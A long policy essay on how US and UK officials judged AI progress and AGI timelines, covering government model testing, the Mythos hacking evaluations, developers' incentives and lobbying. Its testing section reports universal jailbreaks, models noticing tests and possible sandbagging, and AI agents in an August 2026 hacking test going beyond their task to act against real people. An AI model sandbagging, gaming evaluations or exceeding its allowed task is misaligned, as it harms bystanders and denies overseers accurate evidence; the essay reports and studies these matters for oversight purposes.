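AI's progress in mathematics clearly changed some forecasters' timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, wrote in November that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gave the speed of that progress as a major reason. Many people in AI policy listen to Patel, who doesn't advise a government, but no official seems to have publicly changed an AGI forecast because of a mathematical result.

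Officials did respond to mathematical results that threatened encryption. At the end of November, Anthropic published an internal model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency described separate, unpublished discoveries about codes now in use, and that week US officials urged a faster switch to newer codes. At the 3 December meeting, the task force and the six companies said recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

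AI results that threaten something a government already protects, such as its departments' passwords, reach the responsible officials within days. A result that only shows how capable AI has become, such as a proof about prime numbers, may interest officials just as much, but no agency is responsible for acting on it.

### Other explanations for the American change of course

Pressure from voters is one possible cause. Platformer noted in May that a backlash against data centres was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters, and congressional elections were due in November. The September ceremony, five weeks before the vote, fits this explanation well. But a president trying to please worried voters would normally tell them what he was doing, and Trump signed the June order in private. The details of the review process were also largely confidential in August, according to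 Tucker (2026), *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. On 9 September, advocacy groups were still asking Trump to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

Lobbying explains the policy's form better than its existence. Investors and their allies got the review window cut by two-thirds and kept the review voluntary, but they would presumably have preferred no order. The leading developers were more cooperative. Sources at the companies told Axios they saw a partnership with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps" and wanted to get the new tools to people who defend networks. Those are reasons to go along with a review that officials are already considering.

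The most serious rival explanation for the June ban is Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. On this reading, officials were punishing a company they disliked and used national security as a pretext. Anthropic had refused to change its contract to allow "all lawful use" of its models, and in early March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, called the ban a major escalation of the company's "showdown" with the administration. Lutnick's remark that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests does little to dispel the suspicion that the ban was a punishment. In May, critics had predicted that officials would use model reviews to extract favours or to block models they considered "woke".

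The quarrel may well explain why the government treated Anthropic so roughly, but it can't explain the wider change. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration sought early access from Google, Microsoft and xAI too, none of which was on its blacklist. While the Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic's models, other officials were looking for a way round the blacklist so that agencies could use Mythos, which suggests they believed its abilities and dangers were real.

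Mythos was probably the main cause of the change in officials' views, and the summer's incidents were probably the main reason the change lasted and grew to include concern about loss of control. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sacks was already advising the White House and the same companies were lobbying, and officials concluded that fears about AI had been overblown. Eight or nine months later, they were drafting a review process. Public opinion had soured somewhat in between, but the most obvious difference was that Mythos could break into computers.

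### Which belief changed

Official statements from these two years cover several subjects, and it helps to sort them:

| Date | Who | What they said | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump | DeepSeek's R1 was a "wake-up call" | America's lead over China |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's executive order | Advanced AI raises new security concerns | What AI can do now |
| 17 June 2026 | Von der Leyen | Europeans should be able to use the best models safely | Access to existing models |
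| Late June 2026 | Lutnick | Mythos 5 had adequate safeguards for trusted users | Misuse of an existing model |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump | AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution | How important AI will be |
| 29 September 2026 | The accord | Models should not hack systems in unintended ways | Control of AI |
| 3 November 2026 | Senator Jon Ossoff | AI's own makers warn that it risks human extinction | How dangerous AI could be |
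| 3 December 2026 | Task force and six companies | No immediate, widespread threat to cryptography | What AI can do now |

None of these statements includes a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The last one comes closest to a timeline, but it is about codes. Trump's comparison with the Industrial Revolution implies an enormous change, but the Industrial Revolution took most of a century, so the comparison is as consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's slow forecast as with a fast one.

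Officials certainly had access to predicted dates for advanced AI. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that, according to experts, superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The article appeared in Nextgov, a news site for people who work in and around the federal government. Such predictions came from forecasters and researchers outside government, and an official who read the article may have disregarded them.

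Anyone with an AGI timeline should have shortened it a little after Mythos, because finding and combining software flaws takes long stretches of unaided work on code, as does much of AI research. "AI 2027" moved its forecasts earlier that April because of progress in coding. Officials saw much the same progress that spring but, at least in public, drew conclusions only about security.

Their policies, like the earlier compute thresholds, are also compatible with almost any timeline. Someone who expected superintelligence within a year or two might want more than voluntary audits with no end date, but might also think that any stronger rule would let China take the lead. Officials may have said more in private.

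Congress has ordered a report from the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, due by 31 January 2027, the same day as the companies' internal standards. The report may include an official estimate of when AGI will arrive, which could be compared with the White House's 2016 estimate of "at least decades."

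## Testing by government AI institutes

In late 2023 Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models, so that officials would not have to rely on developers' claims about what their models could do. The British one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has since tested more than 30 models. The American one is now called CAISSI, its third name in three years. Their tests are the closest either government has to its own evidence about AI progress, although developers still decide which models the institutes can test.

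### The British bargain over access

AI companies promised Rishi Sunak early access to their models in May 2023 but later refused to hand over the weights. TIME reports that they feared other governments, including undemocratic ones, would want the same. British officials privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

Without the weights, the institute had to test models on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch. Some researchers worried that a developer who saw the tests could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

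Testers therefore ask models about harmless substitutes for dangerous material. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model that can give detailed advice about a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This is probably true for now, but will be less so if developers learn to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

The UK AI Safety Institute had a budget of £100 million, about ten times that of its American counterpart. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

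### How a test works

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the institute tests models. The developer gives testers access to a saved version of the model, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. The simplest tasks are questions that a computer can mark. In harder ones, the model has to write a complete laboratory protocol or break into a simulated computer network on its own.

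Some studies test how much a model helps people. The institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet.

A model's score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. The institute's biology questions are so hard that people with relevant PhDs scored only 38%. The best models of 2025 scored about 1.6 times that, or roughly 61%. Without the PhD score, an official could easily have mistaken this for a mediocre result.

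Testers also have to draw out a model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A model may fail because it can't do the task, or because the testers gave it poor instructions and too few tools. In one experiment, two weeks of work on a model's instructions and tools raised its score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Officials can therefore learn more from a model's success than from its failure, and the institute says it may generally be underestimating what models can do.

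The institute reports its findings to the developer and to security officials but tells the public less. The Trends Report doesn't name the models behind its results, and the institute withholds details of the most dangerous tasks.

### The Mythos test of April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, UK AISI was the only non-American body that had access to the model for safety testing, and it published its results within a week.

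The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The institute estimated this would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

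With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded six times out of ten. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also took over a second network, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to take over.

The results largely confirmed what Anthropic had said about Mythos working alone and chaining flaws together. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reasonably treated them as independent support for the company's claims. But the test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the networks and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say how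 the model would do against well-defended ones.

The think tank CEPA nevertheless described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". The simulated networks weren't secure, and the first version failed on Cooling Tower, the one designed to resemble industrial equipment. An official who read only CEPA's summary would have been more alarmed than the testers were.

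The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their computers, worked with the institute on guidance about frontier AI. When the White House began considering whether to review new models that spring, Platformer reported that people in the administration and the industry said the process could resemble Britain's.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The Mythos test covered one model and one kind of danger. The Trends Report combines two years of results across several fields:

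| Task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Simplified steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

The institute didn't name the models, so nobody can use these figures to check a particular company's claim, but the figures do support what developers had been telling officials about the general pace of progress. The safety results were less favorable to the companies, because the testers found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, for every system they tried. Some safeguards had improved, though. An expert took 10 minutes to find such a trick for biological questions on one model, and more than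 seven hours on another released six months later.

The institute also wrote that it was "plausible" that the trend would lead to AGI "in the coming years", by which it meant AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. That went further than the 2021 national strategy, which had taken the possibility of AGI seriously without saying when it might come. But "plausible" is as vague here as in the International AI Safety Report, and the institute said in the same document that nobody should read it as a forecast.

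The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) said that the findings would inform policy decisions and that the government was preparing for the possibility of "rapid transformative impacts" from AI. This shows that the government publicly accepted the institute's view, but the factsheet doesn't identify any decision that the report changed.

### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

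The American institute, then called CAISI, gave officials the clearest example of a model doing worse in a government test than its developer had claimed. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, then about eight months old.

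CAISI used nine benchmarks, which it had chosen before seeing the results. These six show where the difference came from:

| Benchmark | Questions kept from the public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | Mostly | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking | No | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
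| Fixing software | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Graduate-level science | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics | No | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek's model did almost as well as its rivals on the familiar science and maths tests but much worse on the two with hidden questions. Its training data may have included questions similar to those on the familiar tests, or DeepSeek may have chosen to report the benchmarks on which the model did well. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

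To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the same logistic function METR uses. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. It would solve about 93% of the tasks DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

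The UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open model performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This result covers only one field, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's figure of eight months, but it suggests that the gap may be somewhat smaller.

Fixing the benchmarks in advance was a good protection against pressure from CAISI's own department, which wanted a particular answer, though someone still had to choose the benchmarks. In September 2025 CAISI had compared three older DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found the Chinese models weaker and much easier to hijack. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and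 shortsighted". A result that favoured DeepSeek would have embarrassed Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI.

Republican Senator Ted Budd also used the comparisons, praising CAISI in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) for showing the public how well Chinese models performed. As with DeepSeek's R1, the officials who used these results were interested in America's lead and drew no conclusion about when AGI would arrive.

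### Consent, secrecy and models that recognise tests

UK AISI can't make a company submit a model or fix a problem. Its testers know that a developer that disliked a harsh result could refuse to provide its next model. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid while testing was voluntary. Labour promised binding rules for the leading developers before it won the 2024 election, but in October 2026 *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) still described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew.

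The institute says developers keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. Developers also get expert help. According to CEPA, the testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and all were gone by the time OpenAI released the model. This help makes cooperation more attractive to companies that want to find problems than to those that don't.

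TIME reported that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often didn't disclose its test results or whether companies had acted on them. It makes sense to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't be told that a company has fixed a fault. Irving also said that the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks. The institute can therefore report dangers it finds, but it can't certify that a model is safe.

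O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, and that some adjust their answers. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would make AI look less advanced than it is. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for sandbagging and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed the test and behaved differently. The search relied on models' written reasoning, and the institute accepts that it could have missed sandbagging that left no trace there.

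Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need to look inside the models to deal with this. That would reopen the 2023 dispute. TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute lacked the expertise and access to examine weights properly. Irving said the institute would ask for the weights again "more intensely" if it needed them.

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a hacking test and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. On 1 October the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. Because of the pause, the British government had less new evidence than usual for several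 weeks about hacking, the AI ability that worried it most.

### From a test result to a forecast

A test measures what a model can do now. To estimate from the results when AGI will arrive, someone has to assume how fast progress will continue and what level of capability counts as AGI.

Forecasts of when models will complete long tasks depend heavily on the assumed doubling time, as UK AISI's estimates show. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, could complete 16-minute hacking tasks 80% of the time. Reaching the same success rate on month-long tasks (167 hours of work) would take about 9.3 doublings, which would happen by late 2031 on the November estimate and by spring 2029 on the February one. Mythos and GPT-5.5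 later exceeded both trends.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute did not forecast when AI would reach any particular level, and warned that its evidence couldn't support such a forecast. Only six of its tasks took a person eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. The testers had limited how much text each model could process so that they could compare old models with new ones. Without that limit, the best models succeeded too often for the tests to measure their ability. The institute is building harder networks with active defences, which should help for a while.

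Even a perfect measurement of hacking ability would not show that the second assumption is true, because a model that could break into any computer might still be bad at running a school.

The institute's directors eventually wrote to Andy Burnham, then prime minister, about a question close to timelines. On 30 November 2026 he read to a committee of MPs from their letter, which he had received the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The directors said that companies had begun to use AI in building new models, and that there was evidence it was speeding up their work. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the trend would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no people involved. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace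 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham asked MPs to treat the day as the start of "a new conversation about AI" and wanted a G20 agreement in 2027, but he gave no date for AGI. He could quote his own government's testers, who had no model to sell, whereas Sunak had justified his interest in AI safety in 2023 by quoting the developers. The letter probably wasn't what first persuaded Burnham, because it arrived the day before the hearing and Byrne's committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier. He was also repeating a claim about work inside the companies, which is much harder for a government to test than a released model.

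### Who controls the testers

A government institute that is independent of AI companies can still depend on politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

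Members of both parties objected. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again, and in August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked Lutnick about the missing director and missing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). Both wanted the comparisons with China. The ban on publishing therefore deprived the administration of a kind of evidence that its own supporters liked, so it is less likely that officials were simply hiding inconvenient results. They may have considered the reviews too sensitive once models like Mythos existed.

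In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

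Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre's informal reporting isn't evidence that anyone has altered a result, but it leaves few records, so outsiders would struggle to find out if someone did. They also can't compare the centre's results with anyone else's while it doesn't publish them.

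UK AISI is part of the technology department, so it isn't independent of ministers. One of its directors, Henry de Zoete, advised Sunak in Downing Street. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These ties probably help the institute's warnings reach the prime minister quickly, but could also make it reluctant to contradict him. The main protection against this is that it still publishes many of its methods and results, including the report of its own failed test in August.

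## Developers' incentives when they tell governments about timelines

Government testers can measure the models that companies give them, but only the companies have seen the next ones. An official who wants to know when AGI will arrive therefore ends up asking people who stand to gain or lose from the answer. Their honesty affects how much the official should believe them, but what they would have said if AGI were a long way off matters more.

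### What companies gain from each answer

A short timeline helps a company raise money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market while preparing to sell shares. That is about the size of the US economy, and a market that large makes sense only if AI will soon do a large share of the world's paid work.

A short timeline also strengthens a company's requests to governments. If AGI is two years away, there is a better case for building power stations quickly and for keeping advanced chips from Chinese competitors. Legislators may also accept strict rules that big companies can afford to follow more easily than start-ups.

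Predicting a long timeline helps a company avoid rules altogether, because legislators see no hurry to pass them. It also keeps customers calm and reduces legal risk, since a company that has predicted a danger will struggle to convince a court that the danger was unforeseeable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Microsoft mostly sells AI to offices, which it can do without AGI.

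In 2023 and 2024, the warnings about AI came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon mostly played down the danger. If frightening predictions were simply good for business, more big technology companies would probably have made them.

Many of the people giving those warnings probably believed them. An employee of one leading company, who had discussed the subject privately with most of them, told a journalist that their concern was usually genuine. But their sincerity is weak evidence that AGI is near, because people who expect AGI soon are the ones who start AGI companies. Founders would sincerely predict it even if they were wrong.

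### How much a listener should update

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within five years, and then a company says that it will arrive by then. The official's new estimate should be:

new probability = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the official's starting probability, t is the chance that the company would say "soon" if that were true, and f is the chance that it would say "soon" if that were false. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured t or f for any real company.

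| Who says "soon" | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Estimate rises from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Three companies, treated as independent | 90% each | 60% each | 27% |
| An independent tester | 70% | 10% | 44% |

In 10 of 100 imagined worlds, AGI is five years away or less. The company says "soon" in 9 of those 10, but also in 54 of the other 90, so only 9 of its 63 predictions of "soon" are right, or 14%. The tester says "soon" in 7 of the 10 and in 9 of the 90, so 7 of its 16 predictions are right, or 44%. The tester misses more real cases than the company, but its prediction of "soon" is much more likely to be right because it raises fewer false alarms.

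The 27% figure is right only if the three companies reached their views separately. If they are repeating one another, as the European Commission's three company heads may have been, the official should stay near 14%.

The official would learn much more if the same company said that AGI was *not* coming soon. The company would say this in 1 of the 10 worlds where AGI is near and in 36 of the 90 where it isn't, so the official's estimate should fall from 10% to about 3%. Officials can therefore learn more when a company lengthens its timeline than when it repeats a short one.

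So far this section has treated the company's bias as a fixed number. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how an adviser with a stake in the decision chooses what to say. Suppose the right strength of government response is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows where. The official wants to match the right value, but the company wants a response 10 points stronger. The company can't credibly report an exact number. If the official believed whatever number it reported, the company would add 10 to the right value, and an official who expected that would subtract 10.

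The company can still credibly say whether the right value is below or above 30. The official then picks the middle of that range, either 15 or 65. If the right value is 30, the company wants a response of 40, which is 25 points from both. It prefers 15 when the value is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it gains nothing by lying. The official learns only which range the value is in. If the company wanted a response 25 or more points too strong, the official would learn nothing.

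On this model, an interested company can credibly tell officials that AGI might be near, but they learn nothing more if it gives a precise date. The model assumes that officials know whether the company gains by making AGI seem nearer or further away. They often don't, because a company may want them to worry enough to restrict chip exports but not enough to require licenses for its models. The model also assumes that companies face no penalty for what they say and that nobody can check it, but companies sometimes talk to audiences who can punish them for being wrong.

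### What companies told legislators, the White House and investors

One test for bias is whether a company tells different audiences different things. Sam Altman changed what he asked of the Senate. In May 2023 he proposed an agency to license the most powerful models, but in May 2025 he told another committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

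Four months before the second hearing, Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He had told senators in 2023 that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, so by his own reasoning the case for it should have become stronger. His support may have weakened because Chinese competition had become more serious since 2023, because Republicans hostile to regulation now ran Congress, or because OpenAI had a much bigger business to protect. He may also just have changed his mind. An official who used Altman's support for regulation to judge how near he thought AGI was would have wrongly concluded that he now thought it was further away.

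Anthropic has been more consistent:

| Date | Audience | What Anthropic said about timing | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | White House science office | It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Stricter chip controls, government testing and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
| June 2026 | The public | AI that builds its own successor could come sooner than most institutions were ready for | Preparation for a coordinated slowdown |
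| November 2026 | Investors | Its next models might soon reach its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration in research | Buyers for its shares |

Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House defined powerful AI by much the same Nobel-level standard as Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, and Anthropic attributed the submission's date to that essay when announcing it. But the submission left out the essay's caveat that powerful AI might take much longer. Even so, the White House heard much the same forecast as everyone else, because by January 2025 Amodei was saying publicly that 2026 or 2027 was most likely.

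The requests in the submission are consistent with both sincere belief and self-interest. A company could want to keep the chips away from China because it expected a machine with the abilities of a Nobel laureate within two years, or because it wanted less competition. The requested 50 gigawatts is roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, and Anthropic would have been among the companies using it.

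Anthropic's public statement of June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, was more careful. It acknowledged that AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was "not inevitable". In its best-known figure, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic reported this figure about itself, and code volume is easily inflated because AI can quickly write code that nobody needs. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors.

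Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, is the most interesting document of the set because a company can be sued over what it tells investors. The State of AI, a news site, argued that warning of extinction had until then carried little risk for Anthropic, and had even helped its brand, but that putting such warnings in a prospectus makes them a legal matter.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing, including a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

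However, shareholders are much more likely to sue a company for omitting a risk than for listing one that never materialises. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, so a risk factor is better evidence that managers think something is possible than that they think it is likely. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

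Anthropic added its clearest statement about timing on 2 November. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing, the company based its forecast on internal measurements and on what it expected of its next models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold. It also admitted that it had noticed a large acceleration in its own research only after it had happened.

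That admission weakens the usual reason for trusting developers, which is that they know things nobody else does. They do see new models first, but if a company can miss a big change in its own pace of work, it has less of an advantage in judging the rate of progress than it seems.

Readers disagreed about whether the prospectus oversold AI or understated its dangers. The Chinese report noted that sceptics would see talk of self-improving AI as advertising, since warning that a product may soon become extremely powerful also helps to sell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company had played down the danger and tried to sound as normal as possible. His view has some merit, since Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and "could pose" is a much milder way to describe such a risk.

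Anthropic told the White House and investors consistent things about timelines, which is modest evidence that it was sincere. A company that had invented a date to impress the White House would probably have been vaguer with investors, who could sue. But the evidence is weakened because a short timeline helped Anthropic with both audiences, potentially bringing chip controls from the White House and money from investors. Better evidence would be a short timeline given to someone who might penalize the company for it, such as a regulator deciding whether to block its next model.

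### Other ways to influence officials

Companies can influence policy without saying anything false about AGI. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry affects American AI policy. The experts most often named agenda-setting, or influence over which issues officials consider, which came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. Officials' deference to high-status people in the industry and influence over the media each came up in 7.

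Even honest forecasts of AGI can set the agenda, because senators who spend time on superintelligence have less time for privacy or copyright. O'Shaughnessy made this complaint about Altman's first hearing. A company also shapes what a minister knows by choosing which internal results to show.

The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasize some goals. Industry's critics in the White House have mostly worried that frightened officials would regulate too much. Both could happen, in different countries or at different times.

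Seventeen interviews can show what informed people believe about lobbying, but not how often it works. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, has the same limitation. It examines news articles published around major AI events and identifies 27 patterns of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News coverage can reveal public lobbying, but it would miss most of what happens in private briefings, where officials probably hear the boldest claims about timelines.

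Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for people who study AI. Officials would then hear from more sources like the tester in the earlier example and depend less on sources like the company.

### The dispute over pacing

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Altman and Musk responded favourably. In a second part that November, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

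David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", using the term broadly to accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. Strictly, the term means that an industry has taken control of its own regulator. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the classic example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never let in a new major carrier.

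Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, but the employees who signed the July letter had already given the usual answer, that a company that slows down alone would lose too much to its competitors. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this account of Anthropic's position. The company would accept evaluators inside its offices even if no other company did, but it would do the rest only if the whole industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

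That defence is coherent, but a company with no intention of slowing down would say the same thing. Karpf accepted that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous and granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but he objected that the company leading the race should not set its speed. Noah (2026) similarly argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the rules.

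Whether the proposals would protect Anthropic from competition depends on their details. The waiting period would apply only to companies with a much stronger model, so it would burden the leaders most and wouldn't affect start-ups. Mandatory assessments would weigh more heavily on smaller companies, because their cost doesn't shrink with the size of the company. A hypothetical $5 million testing bill would be trivial for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but serious for a start-up that had raised $50 million.

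Sacks made his best argument in October, about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, and the largest known training run used about 50 times as many operations. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover ever smaller companies, so Sacks was right that the bill would eventually reach well beyond the frontier. But legislators could fix this by raising the threshold, and Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. He and Amodei disagreed less on that point than the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests.

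Sacks has interests too, as a technology investor. More importantly, Amodei could want to hold back competitors, as Sacks alleges, and still be right about the timeline. The proposals rest on the claim that AI is starting to speed up its own development. METR's study of Anthropic gives that claim some outside support, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

### Officials who did not believe the companies

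Officials have often been more sceptical than the companies' critics feared. Platformer reports that before Mythos, Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". Vance had said similar things in Paris. All three had heard the warnings and already had an explanation for why companies would give them.

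Congress seems to have been similar. A page on the website of a book about superintelligence, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, relays a policy adviser's view that in June 2025 most members, with some important exceptions, did not believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. This is second-hand, and it comes from people who think Congress should be much more alarmed. Still, their story would have been easier to tell if politicians had believed the companies.

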